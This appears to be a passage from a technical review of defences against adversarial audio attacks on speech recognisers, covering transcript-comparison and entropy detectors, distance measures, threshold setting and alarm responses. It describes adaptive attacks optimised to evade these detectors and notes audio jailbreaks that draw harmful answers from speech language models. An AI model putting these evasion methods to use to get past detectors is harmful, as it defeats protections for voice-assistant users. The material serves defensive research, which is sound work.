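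When a change of precision breaks an attack, the transcript changes more on Whisper than on a CTC model, on average. Switching the FP32 CTC model to BF16 changed 83 of 100 attack transcripts, with an average WER of 26 per cent against the attacker's phrase. Switching the FP32 Whisper model to FP16 changed 72 of 100, with an average WER of 79 per cent. Whisper chooses each piece of text partly from the pieces it has already written, so one changed piece can change the rest of the sentence. A CTC model has no such feedback, so its errors stay local. A detector on a CTC model therefore needs a lower threshold than one on Whisper to catch the same share of broken attacks.

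The loudness of the attacks matters too. On five of the 12 recognisers, the hidden perturbations were louder than Carlini and Wagner's, and the AUC was 0.14 to 0.30 lower. On the other seven they were quieter, and the AUC was higher on six and 0.01 lower on the seventh. We would expect this pattern if the quietest perturbations are the most fragile.

Loudness does not explain the difference between the designs, though, because the attacks on the Transformer were much quieter than those on the CTC model but survived more often. Pizarro and colleagues suggest that large-scale pretraining and built-in mixed precision make the Transformer and Whisper less sensitive to the change of format, but did not test this.

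On a CTC model and one graphics card, the method took 0.08 seconds per clip on average, compared with 7.36 seconds for noise flooding. It needs only the final text. But whoever runs it must be able to choose the recogniser's numeric format, which customers of a cloud transcription service usually cannot do.

### Reading the probabilities directly

DistriBlock does not compare transcripts at all. It assumes that a recogniser is less certain about adversarial audio and measures the uncertainty in a single run. One of its measures is the entropy of the probabilities in each time step:

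$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

The entropy is about 0.11 if a recogniser gives three characters probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and about 1.03 if it gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Besides entropy, DistriBlock uses the largest, smallest and median probability at each step, and two measures of how much the probabilities change from one step to the next. It summarises each of these six measures over the whole recording in four ways, giving 24 possible scores. A detector can use one score, combine several by voting, or feed them all to a small neural network.

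In the original experiments on seven recognisers, Pizarro and colleagues were surprised to find that the best single score was the median probability averaged over the recording. Average entropy did about as well. The median score had an average AUC of 0.99 against Carlini and Wagner's attack, and 0.97 when the benign speech was noisy. With thresholds meant to keep false alarms at or below 1 per cent, it classified 91.6 per cent of clips correctly, compared with 86.7 per cent for cutting and 85.0 per cent for noise flooding.

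Untargeted attacks were harder for DistriBlock to detect, as they were for the comparison tests. The same score had an AUC of 0.90 on Kenansville and 0.87 on a gradient attack, but only 0.60 on the genetic attack. With thresholds required to catch at least half of the attacks, the false alarm rate averaged 49 per cent over the three attacks, which is far too high for real use.

The 2026 comparison contains no untargeted attacks, so the nearest evidence on changing precision against them comes from Liao and colleagues, who tested a defence on Whisper called "PVP Vote", presumably a vote between transcripts produced in different numerical formats. The vote left the WER on clean speech at 4.8 per cent. It lowered the WER from 61 to 46 per cent under a standard gradient attack, but only from 78 to 76 per cent under a stronger one. Under their own attack, the WER was slightly higher with the vote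 (79 per cent) than without it (75 per cent). They did not measure how often the individual transcripts disagreed, so a detector based on that disagreement might do better than the vote.

### An attacker who plans for all three formats

An informed attacker can include every format in the search. Pizarro and colleagues added up the losses for the target phrase over the three formats and minimised the total:

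$$\min_{\delta}\; \lVert\delta\rVert + c \sum_{p} \tfrac{1}{3}\, \ell_p(x+\delta,\, y_t)$$

Here $\ell_p$ is the loss in format $p$ and $y_t$ is the attacker's phrase. This attack is easier than the one on WaveGuard's reconstruction methods, because every format runs the same network and passes gradients normally.

They tested it on three CTC models for German. Every attack produced its exact target phrase, and the AUC fell from 0.86–0.94 to 0.47 or 0.48. These scores are just below 0.5 because the attacks now gave identical text in every format, while a few benign clips did not. Counting ties as half, the scores imply that about 4 to 6 per cent of benign clips changed, which is also the false alarm rate of a detector that flags any difference.

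The attacker had to make the perturbations only slightly louder to evade the detector. Averaged over short frames, the speech was 19 to 20 dB louder than the ordinary perturbations and 17 to 19 dB louder than the adaptive ones. This increase of 1 to 2.4 dB is closer to the one needed to beat WaveGuard's filters than to the roughly 30 dB needed to beat its mel spectrogram. Rounding inside the network evidently destroys very little of the attacker's signal.

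They then combined the method with DistriBlock in two ways. One version uses the transcript score together with the average entropy from a single run. The other drops the transcripts and uses the average entropy in each of the three formats. The table gives the AUC against ordinary attacks, then the AUC and the speech-to-perturbation ratio for attacks designed to beat each detector. A lower ratio means the perturbation is louder relative to the speech.

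| Detector | AUC, ordinary attacks | AUC, adaptive attacks | Ratio, adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision-Varying Prediction | 0.86–0.94 | 0.47–0.48 | 17.4 to 18.8 dB |
| DistriBlock | 0.95–0.96 | 0.68–0.70 | 14.5 to 15.3 dB |
| Transcript score and entropy | 0.98–0.99 | 0.63–0.64 | 8.4 to 10.1 dB |
| Entropy in three formats | 0.95–0.96 | 0.47–0.53 | −0.5 to 3.6 dB |

Together with entropy, comparing transcripts detected ordinary attacks better than either method alone, and it forced adaptive attackers to use three to four times the amplitude of an ordinary attack. The three-format entropy detector forced them to use six to nine times the ordinary amplitude, which made the perturbation nearly as loud as the speech or slightly louder. Few listeners would miss a perturbation that loud, though there was no listening test.

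Perturbations may also be loud because the attack searched poorly for quieter ones. In the original DistriBlock experiments, the adaptive attack on a German recogniser added noise 12 dB louder than the speech. The newer attack on DistriBlock added noise about 15 dB quieter than the speech, although it only partly evaded the detector. A better search could also reduce the noise needed to beat the combined detectors. All of these adaptive tests used German CTC models, so it is unknown how much noise an attacker would need to beat a combined detector on Whisper.

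### Language models that listen

Some newer systems are speech language models, which answer audio directly, so an attacker can aim for a harmful answer instead of a false command. These models may not produce a transcript, which makes the comparison test harder to apply. Comparing their answers by edit distance would raise false alarms, because a model can word its answer to an innocent question differently each time. A detector would have to compare what the answers mean, or whether the model agrees or refuses to help.

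*Beyond Text* (2025) proposes a test of this kind, in which the model would judge the safety of the audio and of its written transcript separately, and a difference between the two judgements would be treated as a sign of manipulation. The paper reports no measured detection rate, and it notes that the extra runs could multiply the computation needed, so a system might have to reserve the check for high-risk content. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes defences that need no retraining, which add noise to the audio, insert signals meant to trigger the model's safety behaviour, or adjust the model's internal activations. There appears to be no published false alarm rate or miss rate for a two-output comparison on a speech language model.

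Experiments on whether attacks survive changes to the audio give some idea of how well such a detector might work. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) reports that compressing the audio with EnCodec, a neural codec, stopped an attack on a Qwen model almost every time. Comparing the model's answers before and after EnCodec compression would therefore probably detect that attack, but nobody has measured how often the codec changes the model's answers to ordinary speech.

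MP3 compression would be a poor choice against another attack. *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025) tested the attack with 23 harmful requests on Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal. It succeeded on 16 requests (69.6 per cent) both with and without MP3 compression at 128 kilobits per second, and on 17 (73.9 per cent) with added noise. Most of these attacks would produce a harmful answer both before and after the transformation, so a detector that compared the two answers would miss them.

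## Choosing the distance and the threshold

Every detector of this kind compares two transcripts and raises an alarm if they differ enough. The distance measure determines which differences count, and the threshold determines how many ordinary users the system interrupts for each attack it catches.

### Exact match, characters and words

The simplest rule is exact match, which flags audio if its two transcripts differ at all. This amounts to a threshold of 0. Yang and colleagues used this rule on 25 songs with hidden commands, and rounding the samples to multiples of 256 changed every transcript. That result covers only attacks, and exact match suits only very mild transformations, such as changing the recogniser's number format, which leaves nearly all benign transcripts untouched. Rounding to 6 bits seems to have altered most of the benign transcripts in the WaveGuard experiments by at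 least a letter, so exact match would have flagged most ordinary speech there.

Most detectors therefore measure how much the text changed. The table shows the CER and WER for five pairs of transcripts, calculated by dividing the number of edits by the length of the longer transcript. The first three pairs are invented, and the last two come from WaveGuard's experiments.

| Before the transformation | After it | CER | WER |
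|---|---|---|---|
| lights on | light on | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| set a timer for ten minutes | Set a timer for 10 minutes. | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| unlock the front door | lock the front door | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| browse to evil dot com | srown to withe cot gom | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| hey google | this is no place for you | 0.79 | 1.00 |

Word error rate (WER) is too coarse for short commands. One missing letter in "lights on" makes half the words wrong, and if both transcripts have two words, the only possible values are 0, 0.5 and 1. Character error rate (CER) changes in smaller steps. *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition* (Kühne, Kitchen and colleagues, 2024) uses CER because it did better in preliminary experiments. The choice matters less for whole sentences. In Yang and colleagues' tests of the cutting detector, WER did slightly better on one dataset and CER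 on the other, while the longest common prefix did worst on both.

The third row shows a dangerous attack that the detector would miss. Suppose the speaker says "lock the front door", an attack makes the recogniser write "unlock the front door", and the transformation restores the true sentence. Only two characters out of 21 change, so the CER is 0.10, which is below every threshold that WaveGuard used. A threshold low enough to catch this attack would also flag the harmless change from "lights on" to "light on", which has a larger distance by both measures.

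Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their detector will probably fail when the spoken and malicious texts are very similar. They argue that it still takes away most of the attacker's freedom, since earlier attacks could hide any command in any recording. This helps against an attacker who has to alter another person's speech, but an attacker who makes the recording can choose a sentence that differs from the command by one word.

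The timer example fails because of formatting. Many current recognisers write capitals, punctuation and numerals, and may do so inconsistently. A detector should first standardise both texts, for example by lowercasing them, removing punctuation and spelling out numbers. *FFASR* (2026), a benchmark for speech recorded at a distance, notes that such choices alone can change how recognisers rank by WER.

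Standardising transcripts before comparing them can matter a lot. Zeng and colleagues tested three similarity measures, each with and without first converting the words to a pronunciation code, so that words that sound alike count as equal. One was the Jaccard index, the share of items that two texts have in common. When Google's and Amazon's recognisers checked DeepSpeech's transcript, the plain Jaccard index flagged 38 of 480 benign clips, and adding the pronunciation code reduced that to three. Formatting is probably part of the cause, because Google and Amazon put a full stop after the sentence in the paper's example and DeepSpeech did not. The plain Jaccard index flagged no more than four clips whenever a second version of DeepSpeech was among the checking recognisers.

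The best of the six was the Jaro-Winkler similarity with the pronunciation code. It counts characters that match at nearby positions and gives a higher score when the beginnings match. Across four sets of recognisers, it flagged at most one of the 480 benign clips and missed at most two of the 480 attacks.

### Which length to divide by

Two papers that report a character error rate (CER) may calculate it differently. Hussain and colleagues divide the number of edits by the length of the longer text, which caps the result at 1. Park and colleagues divide by the length of the original transcript, so their result has no upper limit.

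The "hey google" pair, with its 19 edits, has a distance of 0.79 under the first definition. Dividing by the ten characters of the original instead gives 1.9. Because this method allows distances above 1, Park and colleagues could try a threshold of 110 per cent at their highest noise level. Under WaveGuard's definition, a detector with that threshold would never raise an alarm. Dividing by the original also makes the distance depend on which transcript came first. If the two transcripts were swapped, both methods would give 0.79.

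An uncapped distance causes trouble when a detector averages several runs. Suppose a detector makes four noisy transcripts of an ordinary recording. Three match the original, while in the fourth the recogniser invents a long passage, giving an uncapped CER of 2.5. The average is

$$\frac{0 + 0 + 0 + 2.5}{4} \approx 0.63$$

which exceeds Park and colleagues' threshold of 0.60. With the cap, the average cannot exceed 0.25. Whisper makes the problem realistic, because *FFASR* found that recognisers of the Whisper family invent text in heavy noise and that their WER can then pass 100 per cent.

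Empty transcripts need their own rule. Dividing the distance by the original transcript's length fails if that transcript is empty. Dividing by the length of the longer transcript works unless both are empty, and then the detector has nothing to compare. It is safest to treat two empty transcripts as "no command" rather than as agreement.

### Distances based on meaning

Researchers who grade speech recognisers have the same complaint about WER, which counts "unlock" for "lock" as no worse than "light" for "lights". One alternative is SemDist, which *Evaluation of Automatic Speech Recognition Using Generative Large Language Models* (2026) describes. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that reflects its meaning. The distance comes from the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings $e_a$ and $e_b$, for example

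$$d(a,b) = 1 - \frac{e_a \cdot e_b}{\lVert e_a\rVert\,\lVert e_b\rVert}$$

*Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation* (Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues, 2026) compared such measures with people's judgements of English transcripts. WER matched those judgements least, and the best versions of SemDist matched them most, ahead of CER. No language model was best in every setting. The paper recommends CER as a measure that takes little compute and is easy to understand, with SemDist alongside it.

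SemDist may still miss a change from "lock" to "unlock". Opposites appear in much the same sentences, so a language model often gives them similar embeddings. SemDist is more likely to help with false alarms, by giving small distances to rewordings that preserve the meaning.

For a voice assistant, comparing actions looks more promising. *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026) makes a yes-or-no judgment of whether a transcript keeps enough meaning for the system to carry out the speaker's intent. A detector could similarly pass both transcripts to the assistant's command software and raise an alarm if they would lead to different actions. It would accept "lights on" and "light on", as well as both versions of the timer request, but flag "lock" and "unlock". It would also flag "call Anna" when the second transcript reads "call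 Hannah", but asking the user is sensible in that case anyway.

Dictation has no action to compare, so a detector would need a language model to judge the texts. *WAXAL* (2026), which presents a collection of speech in African languages, used Gemini 3.1 Pro to score each transcript as keeping all, part or none of the meaning. It also had the model score on a continuous scale, and native speakers of Akan and Amharic scored 99 pairs on the same scale. Their scores suggested that the model could reliably replace human judges. In a detector, such a judge would add cost and delay, and the attacker would choose some of the text it reads. No published work appears to have tested a meaning-based distance for detecting adversarial audio.

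### Fitting the threshold to known attacks

One way to set the threshold is to collect benign and adversarial recordings and pick the value that classifies the most recordings correctly. Hussain and colleagues did this with 50 benign clips that were not in their main test, and with adversarial versions of those 50 clips made by two attacks on each recogniser.

| Transformation | Threshold, DeepSpeech | Threshold, Lingvo |
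|---|---|---|
| Downsampling | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Quantisation | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Shelf filters | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Mel spectrogram | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| LPC | 0.38 | 0.46 |

A threshold fitted for one transformation or recogniser can therefore be badly wrong for another. The threshold for quantisation on Lingvo is probably low because some of the robust attack's commands barely changed under rounding. The exact values are also not very reliable. When the distances of benign and adversarial clips don't overlap, every threshold in the gap between them gives the same accuracy, and with 50 benign clips that gap is wide.

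A more serious problem is what accuracy rewards. If a share $\pi$ of recordings is adversarial, the miss rate is $m$ and the false alarm rate is $f$, the share of wrong decisions is

$$\pi m + (1-\pi) f$$

On a test set with equal numbers of adversarial and benign recordings, the adversarial proportion $\pi$ is one half, so one extra miss counts the same as one extra false alarm. In real use, $\pi$ is tiny, and accuracy depends mostly on false alarms. If one recording in 100,000 is adversarial, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.999 per cent accurate.

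Kühne and colleagues chose a threshold this way for a detector with overlapping distances. Their transformation adds a little noise to the recording, then cleans it with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise step by step. They attacked 900 Common Voice sentences on DeepSpeech with Carlini and Wagner's method. The most accurate threshold on a tenth of the data was a CER of 0.57, which they then tested on the rest.

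| Sentence length | Attacks caught | Benign flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 seconds | 98% | 24% | 0.92 |
| 3 to 4 seconds | 94% | 19% | 0.90 |
| 6 to 7 seconds | 96% | 23% | 0.89 |

They describe the accuracy, 87 to 88 per cent, as high, but a voice assistant that questioned about one command in five would be unusable. The transformation causes many of the false alarms, since it reduced the share of characters that DeepSpeech got right on clean medium-length sentences from 86 to 67 per cent. The threshold also affects the number of false alarms. Moving it between 0.55 and 0.59 changed the accuracy by only about one percentage point, which suggests that false alarms and misses traded off almost evenly in that range. A higher threshold would have replaced some false alarms with a similar number of misses, which would be better for most uses.

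### Fitting the threshold to ordinary speech

The other way is to choose an acceptable false alarm rate and find the threshold that produces it on benign speech, without using any attacks. *Neural Codec-based Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification* gives the reason: the designers of a system cannot tell whether an incoming recording is adversarial, so they have to set the threshold on genuine speech alone. As a result, the method needs no prior knowledge of the attacks. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MDD*, another study of speaker verification, write the rule as a formula. With benign distances $d_1, \dots, d_n$ and a target rate $\alpha$, it becomes

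$$t = \min\left\{\tau : \frac{\#\{i : d_i > \tau\}}{n} \le \alpha\right\}$$

The threshold is the lowest distance that no more than a share $\alpha$ of the benign recordings exceed. With 1,000 recordings and $\alpha$ set to 1 per cent, ten may exceed it, so the threshold is the eleventh-largest distance.

Lowering the allowed false alarm rate makes a detector miss more attacks, but only slightly more if it separates adversarial from benign audio well. When Bai and colleagues reduced the allowed rate from 10 to 5 per cent, the share of attacks their detector caught fell from 98.0 to 96.9 per cent. For the weakest neural codec they tested, it fell from 58.0 to 45.4 per cent. These detectors compare speaker scores instead of transcripts, but the trade-off is the same.

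Zeng and colleagues tried the method on transcripts, using 2,400 benign clips to set a similarity threshold for each of three recognisers that checked DeepSpeech. They aimed for a false-alarm rate below 5 per cent, which gave thresholds of 0.82, 0.85 and 0.88. Each detector missed at most four of 2,400 attacks, none of which had been used to set the thresholds.

### Why a normal distribution fits badly

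Pizarro and colleagues instead fit a normal distribution to the benign scores from their precision-based detector. For one version of Whisper, the 200 benign scores had a mean of 0.11 and a standard deviation of 1.57, presumably in percentage points of WER. The scores cannot be negative, so a standard deviation 14 times the mean indicates that most are at or near zero and a few are large.

A single recording could account for both figures. If 199 scores are 0 and one is 22.2, then

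$$\text{mean} = \frac{22.2}{200} \approx 0.11, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = 22.2\sqrt{\frac{1}{200}\cdot\frac{199}{200}} \approx 1.57$$

A score of 22.2 is what the detector gives when two number formats agree and the third changes a third of the words.

The fitted curve describes such data badly at both ends. It puts 47 per cent of benign scores below zero, although no score can be negative. It also puts the 22.2 about 14 standard deviations above the mean. Under the curve, a score that high would practically never occur, but one recording in 200 may have had one. A threshold for 1 per cent false alarms would be $0.11 + 2.33 \times 1.57 \approx 3.8$, and nearly all of that comes from one sentence. Without that sentence, the standard deviation would have been 0 and any difference would have set off the alarm. The fit matters for picking a threshold but hardly affects the AUCs that Pizarro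 and colleagues report, because those depend on the order of the scores.

Counting works better. If 97 of 100 benign recordings score 0, the formula above gives a threshold of 0 for any target of 3 per cent or more, so the detector flags any change. For a lower target, the threshold has to come from the sizes of the few changes that occur, which requires many more recordings.

### How many benign recordings a test needs

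A detector that raises no false alarms on 100 benign clips has not shown that it never will. If its true false alarm rate is $f$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent clips is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the largest rate that such a result leaves reasonably possible:

$$(1-f)^{100} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03$$

If $n$ benign clips produce no false alarms, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate is roughly $3/n$, so showing a rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clips. Zeng and colleagues' best figure, 0.04 per cent, is one false alarm in 2,400 clips. By the same reasoning, the upper limit there is about 0.2 per cent, which is much stronger evidence than most of these studies have. Many clips from one speaker or one microphone are not independent, so they provide less evidence than the formula assumes.

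The number of benign recordings also limits the choice of threshold. Suppose the detector sets its threshold at the largest distance among $n$ benign recordings. Barring ties, the next benign recording is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $n+1$, so its distance exceeds the threshold with probability $1/(n+1)$. With 50 recordings, this false-positive rate is about 2 per cent. Reducing it to one in 10,000 takes about 10,000 recordings.

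### Most alarms will be false

Suppose one command in 100,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 99 per cent of attacks with 1 per cent false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m) + (1-\pi)f} = \frac{0.00001 \times 0.99}{0.00001 \times 0.99 + 0.99999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.001$$

About one alarm in 1,000 is real, and the rest interrupt people who did nothing unusual. A household that gives 20 commands a day would see a false alarm every five days. Catching the last 1 per cent of attacks would barely change the ratio of real to false alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000, and confirming that rate would take about 300,000 benign recordings without an alarm.

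Checking fewer commands is easier than building a detector that good. If only 2 per cent of commands can do harm, such as those that unlock doors or send money, the detector needs to check only 2,000 of every 100,000. It raises about 20 false alarms, and if the one attack is among those commands, about one alarm in 21 is real.

### Flagging on any of several transformations

A system can run several transformations and raise an alarm if any of them changes the transcript enough. If $k$ tests make their errors independently, each with false alarm rate $f$ and miss rate $m$, the combined rates are

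$$f_{\text{any}} = 1-(1-f)^k, \qquad m_{\text{any}} = m^k$$

Requiring all $k$ tests to flag the audio instead lowers the false alarm rate to $f^k$ and raises the miss rate to $1-(1-m)^k$. The table uses $f$ = 1 per cent and $m$ = 10 per cent.

| Tests | False alarms, any | Misses, any | False alarms, all | Misses, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 10% | 1.0% | 10% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.01% | 19% |
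| 3 | 3.0% | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 27% |

In practice, the tests' errors aren't independent. A badly recorded sentence is likely to get a different transcript after every transformation, and an attack that differs from the true sentence by one word is likely to go undetected in every test. Flagging audio when any transformation changes its transcript therefore adds fewer false alarms than the table suggests, but it also prevents fewer misses. The voting experiments on one-word commands showed the same trade-off.

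An operator who wants to flag on any of $k$ tests and keep the total false alarm rate below $\alpha$ can set each test's threshold for a rate of $\alpha/k$. This works even when the tests' errors are related. With five transformations and a total of 1 per cent, each test is allowed a rate of 0.2 per cent, and estimating a rate that low again takes hundreds or thousands of benign recordings.

A classifier that uses all the distances together can reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. When Zeng and colleagues compared DeepSpeech with Google's recogniser alone, the detector flagged 1.71 per cent of benign clips and missed 0.46 per cent of attacks. With Amazon's recogniser added, the figures were 0.08 and 0.29 per cent. Presumably the classifier can accept a clip when Amazon agrees with DeepSpeech but Google does not, while a rule that flags any disagreement would flag it. However, this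 classifier had to be trained on examples of attacks.

### Noise, accents, rooms and phone lines

Nearly all the benign speech in these tests was clear and read aloud. Speech in daily use is harder to transcribe, and recognisers that struggle with a recording will probably give less stable transcripts of it. The published evidence on current recognisers mostly counts errors against the true words, which is not the distance a detector measures, but the two are related. If the transcripts before and after a transformation contain $E_1$ and $E_2$ errors, the number of edits between them satisfies

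$$|E_1 - E_2| \;\le\; \text{edits} \;\le\; E_1 + E_2$$

Two accurate transcripts must therefore be close to each other, while two poor ones may be far apart or may share the same mistakes.

*Mind the Accent Gap* (2026) tested recognisers on requests to financial voice assistants from speakers with four groups of British accents. The average WER in each condition was:

| Condition | WER |
|---|---|
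| Clean | 6.0% |
| Echoing room | 9.8% |
| Background noise | 11.8% |
| Telephone line | 12.9% |
| Overlapping speech | 20.0% |
| Combined | 28.6% |

If both transcripts are typical, the inequality limits their average difference to at most about 12 errors per hundred words for a clean request and about 26 for a phone call. The higher limit for phone calls leaves far more room for false alarms.

Moderate noise alone does little harm to the best systems. *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (2025) mixed music and noise into LibriSpeech recordings. Parakeet's WER rose only from 1.9 to 2.2 per cent when the speech was 10 dB louder than the noise, and to 4.8 per cent when they were equally loud. When the noise was 5 dB louder than the speech, Parakeet's WER reached 12.2 per cent and Canary's 19.4. In *When De-noising Hurts* (2025), a study of medical speech, slight noise slightly improved some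 recognisers, while stronger noise hurt Whisper more than the other three. A detector that adds noise as its transformation therefore needs a different noise level for each recogniser.

Speech-recognition error rates vary with accent even before noise is added. In *PAREDA* (2026), a collection of research discussions in several accents, OpenAI's Whisper service got about 18 per cent of words wrong for Australian speakers and 10 per cent for Indian speakers. Added noise raised these rates to 22.5 and 15 per cent, so at least four or five words per hundred must have changed between the clean and noisy transcripts. The actual number may be much higher.

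Good results in one condition don't guarantee good results in another. *Back to Basics* (2026) tested seven recognisers and found that Gemini 3 Pro had an error rate of 3.8 per cent on clean speech, 61.2 per cent on a set of recordings with gaps of noise, and 52.7 per cent on very short utterances. Voice assistants mostly receive short utterances, which had already caused the cutting detector to flag a fifth of benign clips.

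A detector can mistake ordinary noisy speech for an attack. Zeng and colleagues added noise 6 dB louder than the speech to 118 ordinary clips. People could still understand the speech, but more than 80 per cent of the words in the transcripts were wrong. The researchers counted these clips as untargeted attacks and presented it as a success that their detectors flagged over 90 per cent of them at a threshold meant for 5 per cent false alarms. But nobody had tuned the noise to fool a speech recogniser. Someone speaking in a loud workshop could produce a similar recording, and for that person the detector would have a false alarm rate of over 90 per cent.

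Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, warn that a detection threshold may vary with the model and the kind of input. An operator should therefore set it on recordings from the real microphones, rooms and phone lines, and should check the false alarm rate for each group of speakers, because an average can hide large differences between groups. If 90 per cent of users have a false alarm rate of 0.5 per cent and the rest have 5.5 per cent, the overall rate is $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 5.5 = 1$ per cent, but users in the smaller group are interrupted 11 times as often.

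If the threshold were more lenient for noisy recordings, an attacker could add noise to qualify for it. When a recording is too noisy for the two transcripts to agree, asking the speaker to repeat the command is safer than accepting it.

### What an alarm should trigger

Hussain and colleagues designed WaveGuard to alert the user, but they don't say what should happen to the command. The right response depends on what the command can do and whether anyone is there to answer the alert.

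Refusing the command gives the strongest protection but inconveniences genuine users the most when the detector is wrong. It makes sense for a few actions, such as switching off a burglar alarm, if the user has another way to do them. Asking the user to repeat the command is less disruptive. Genuine users will often speak more clearly the second time, but an attacker can also play the recording again. If each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of escaping detection, the chance that at least one of ten attempts does so is $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40$ per cent. The system should therefore count detections and stop accepting sensitive commands by voice after two or three.

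Confirmation suits most commands that could do harm. The assistant should read back the first transcript, because that is the command it would carry out, and a user who hears "unlock the front door" after asking for the opposite will say no. An attacker who controls a loudspeaker in the room could play a spoken "yes", so a payment or a door lock needs a tap on a phone or a PIN. For such actions, confirming every command may be simpler than detecting attacks, and it also stops an attacker who plays the command in a clear voice or changes only one word.

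Logging interrupts nobody, so a much higher false alarm rate is acceptable. A transcription service could keep the text, mark suspicious recordings and have staff listen to those with the largest distances first. Detection speed also matters less. Kühne and colleagues' detector took 8.4 seconds on a laptop to check sentences of 6 to 7 seconds, which is too slow for a conversation but acceptable for uploaded files.

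A system can use the same distance for all three responses, with a different threshold for each. It might log any recording with a distance above 0.1, ask for confirmation above 0.3 and refuse above 0.6, with each threshold set from the false alarm rate that is acceptable for that response. Benign recordings from the logs could also be used to reset the thresholds later. Someone has to check the logged recordings first, because an attacker who submits many recordings with large distances would otherwise push the thresholds up.
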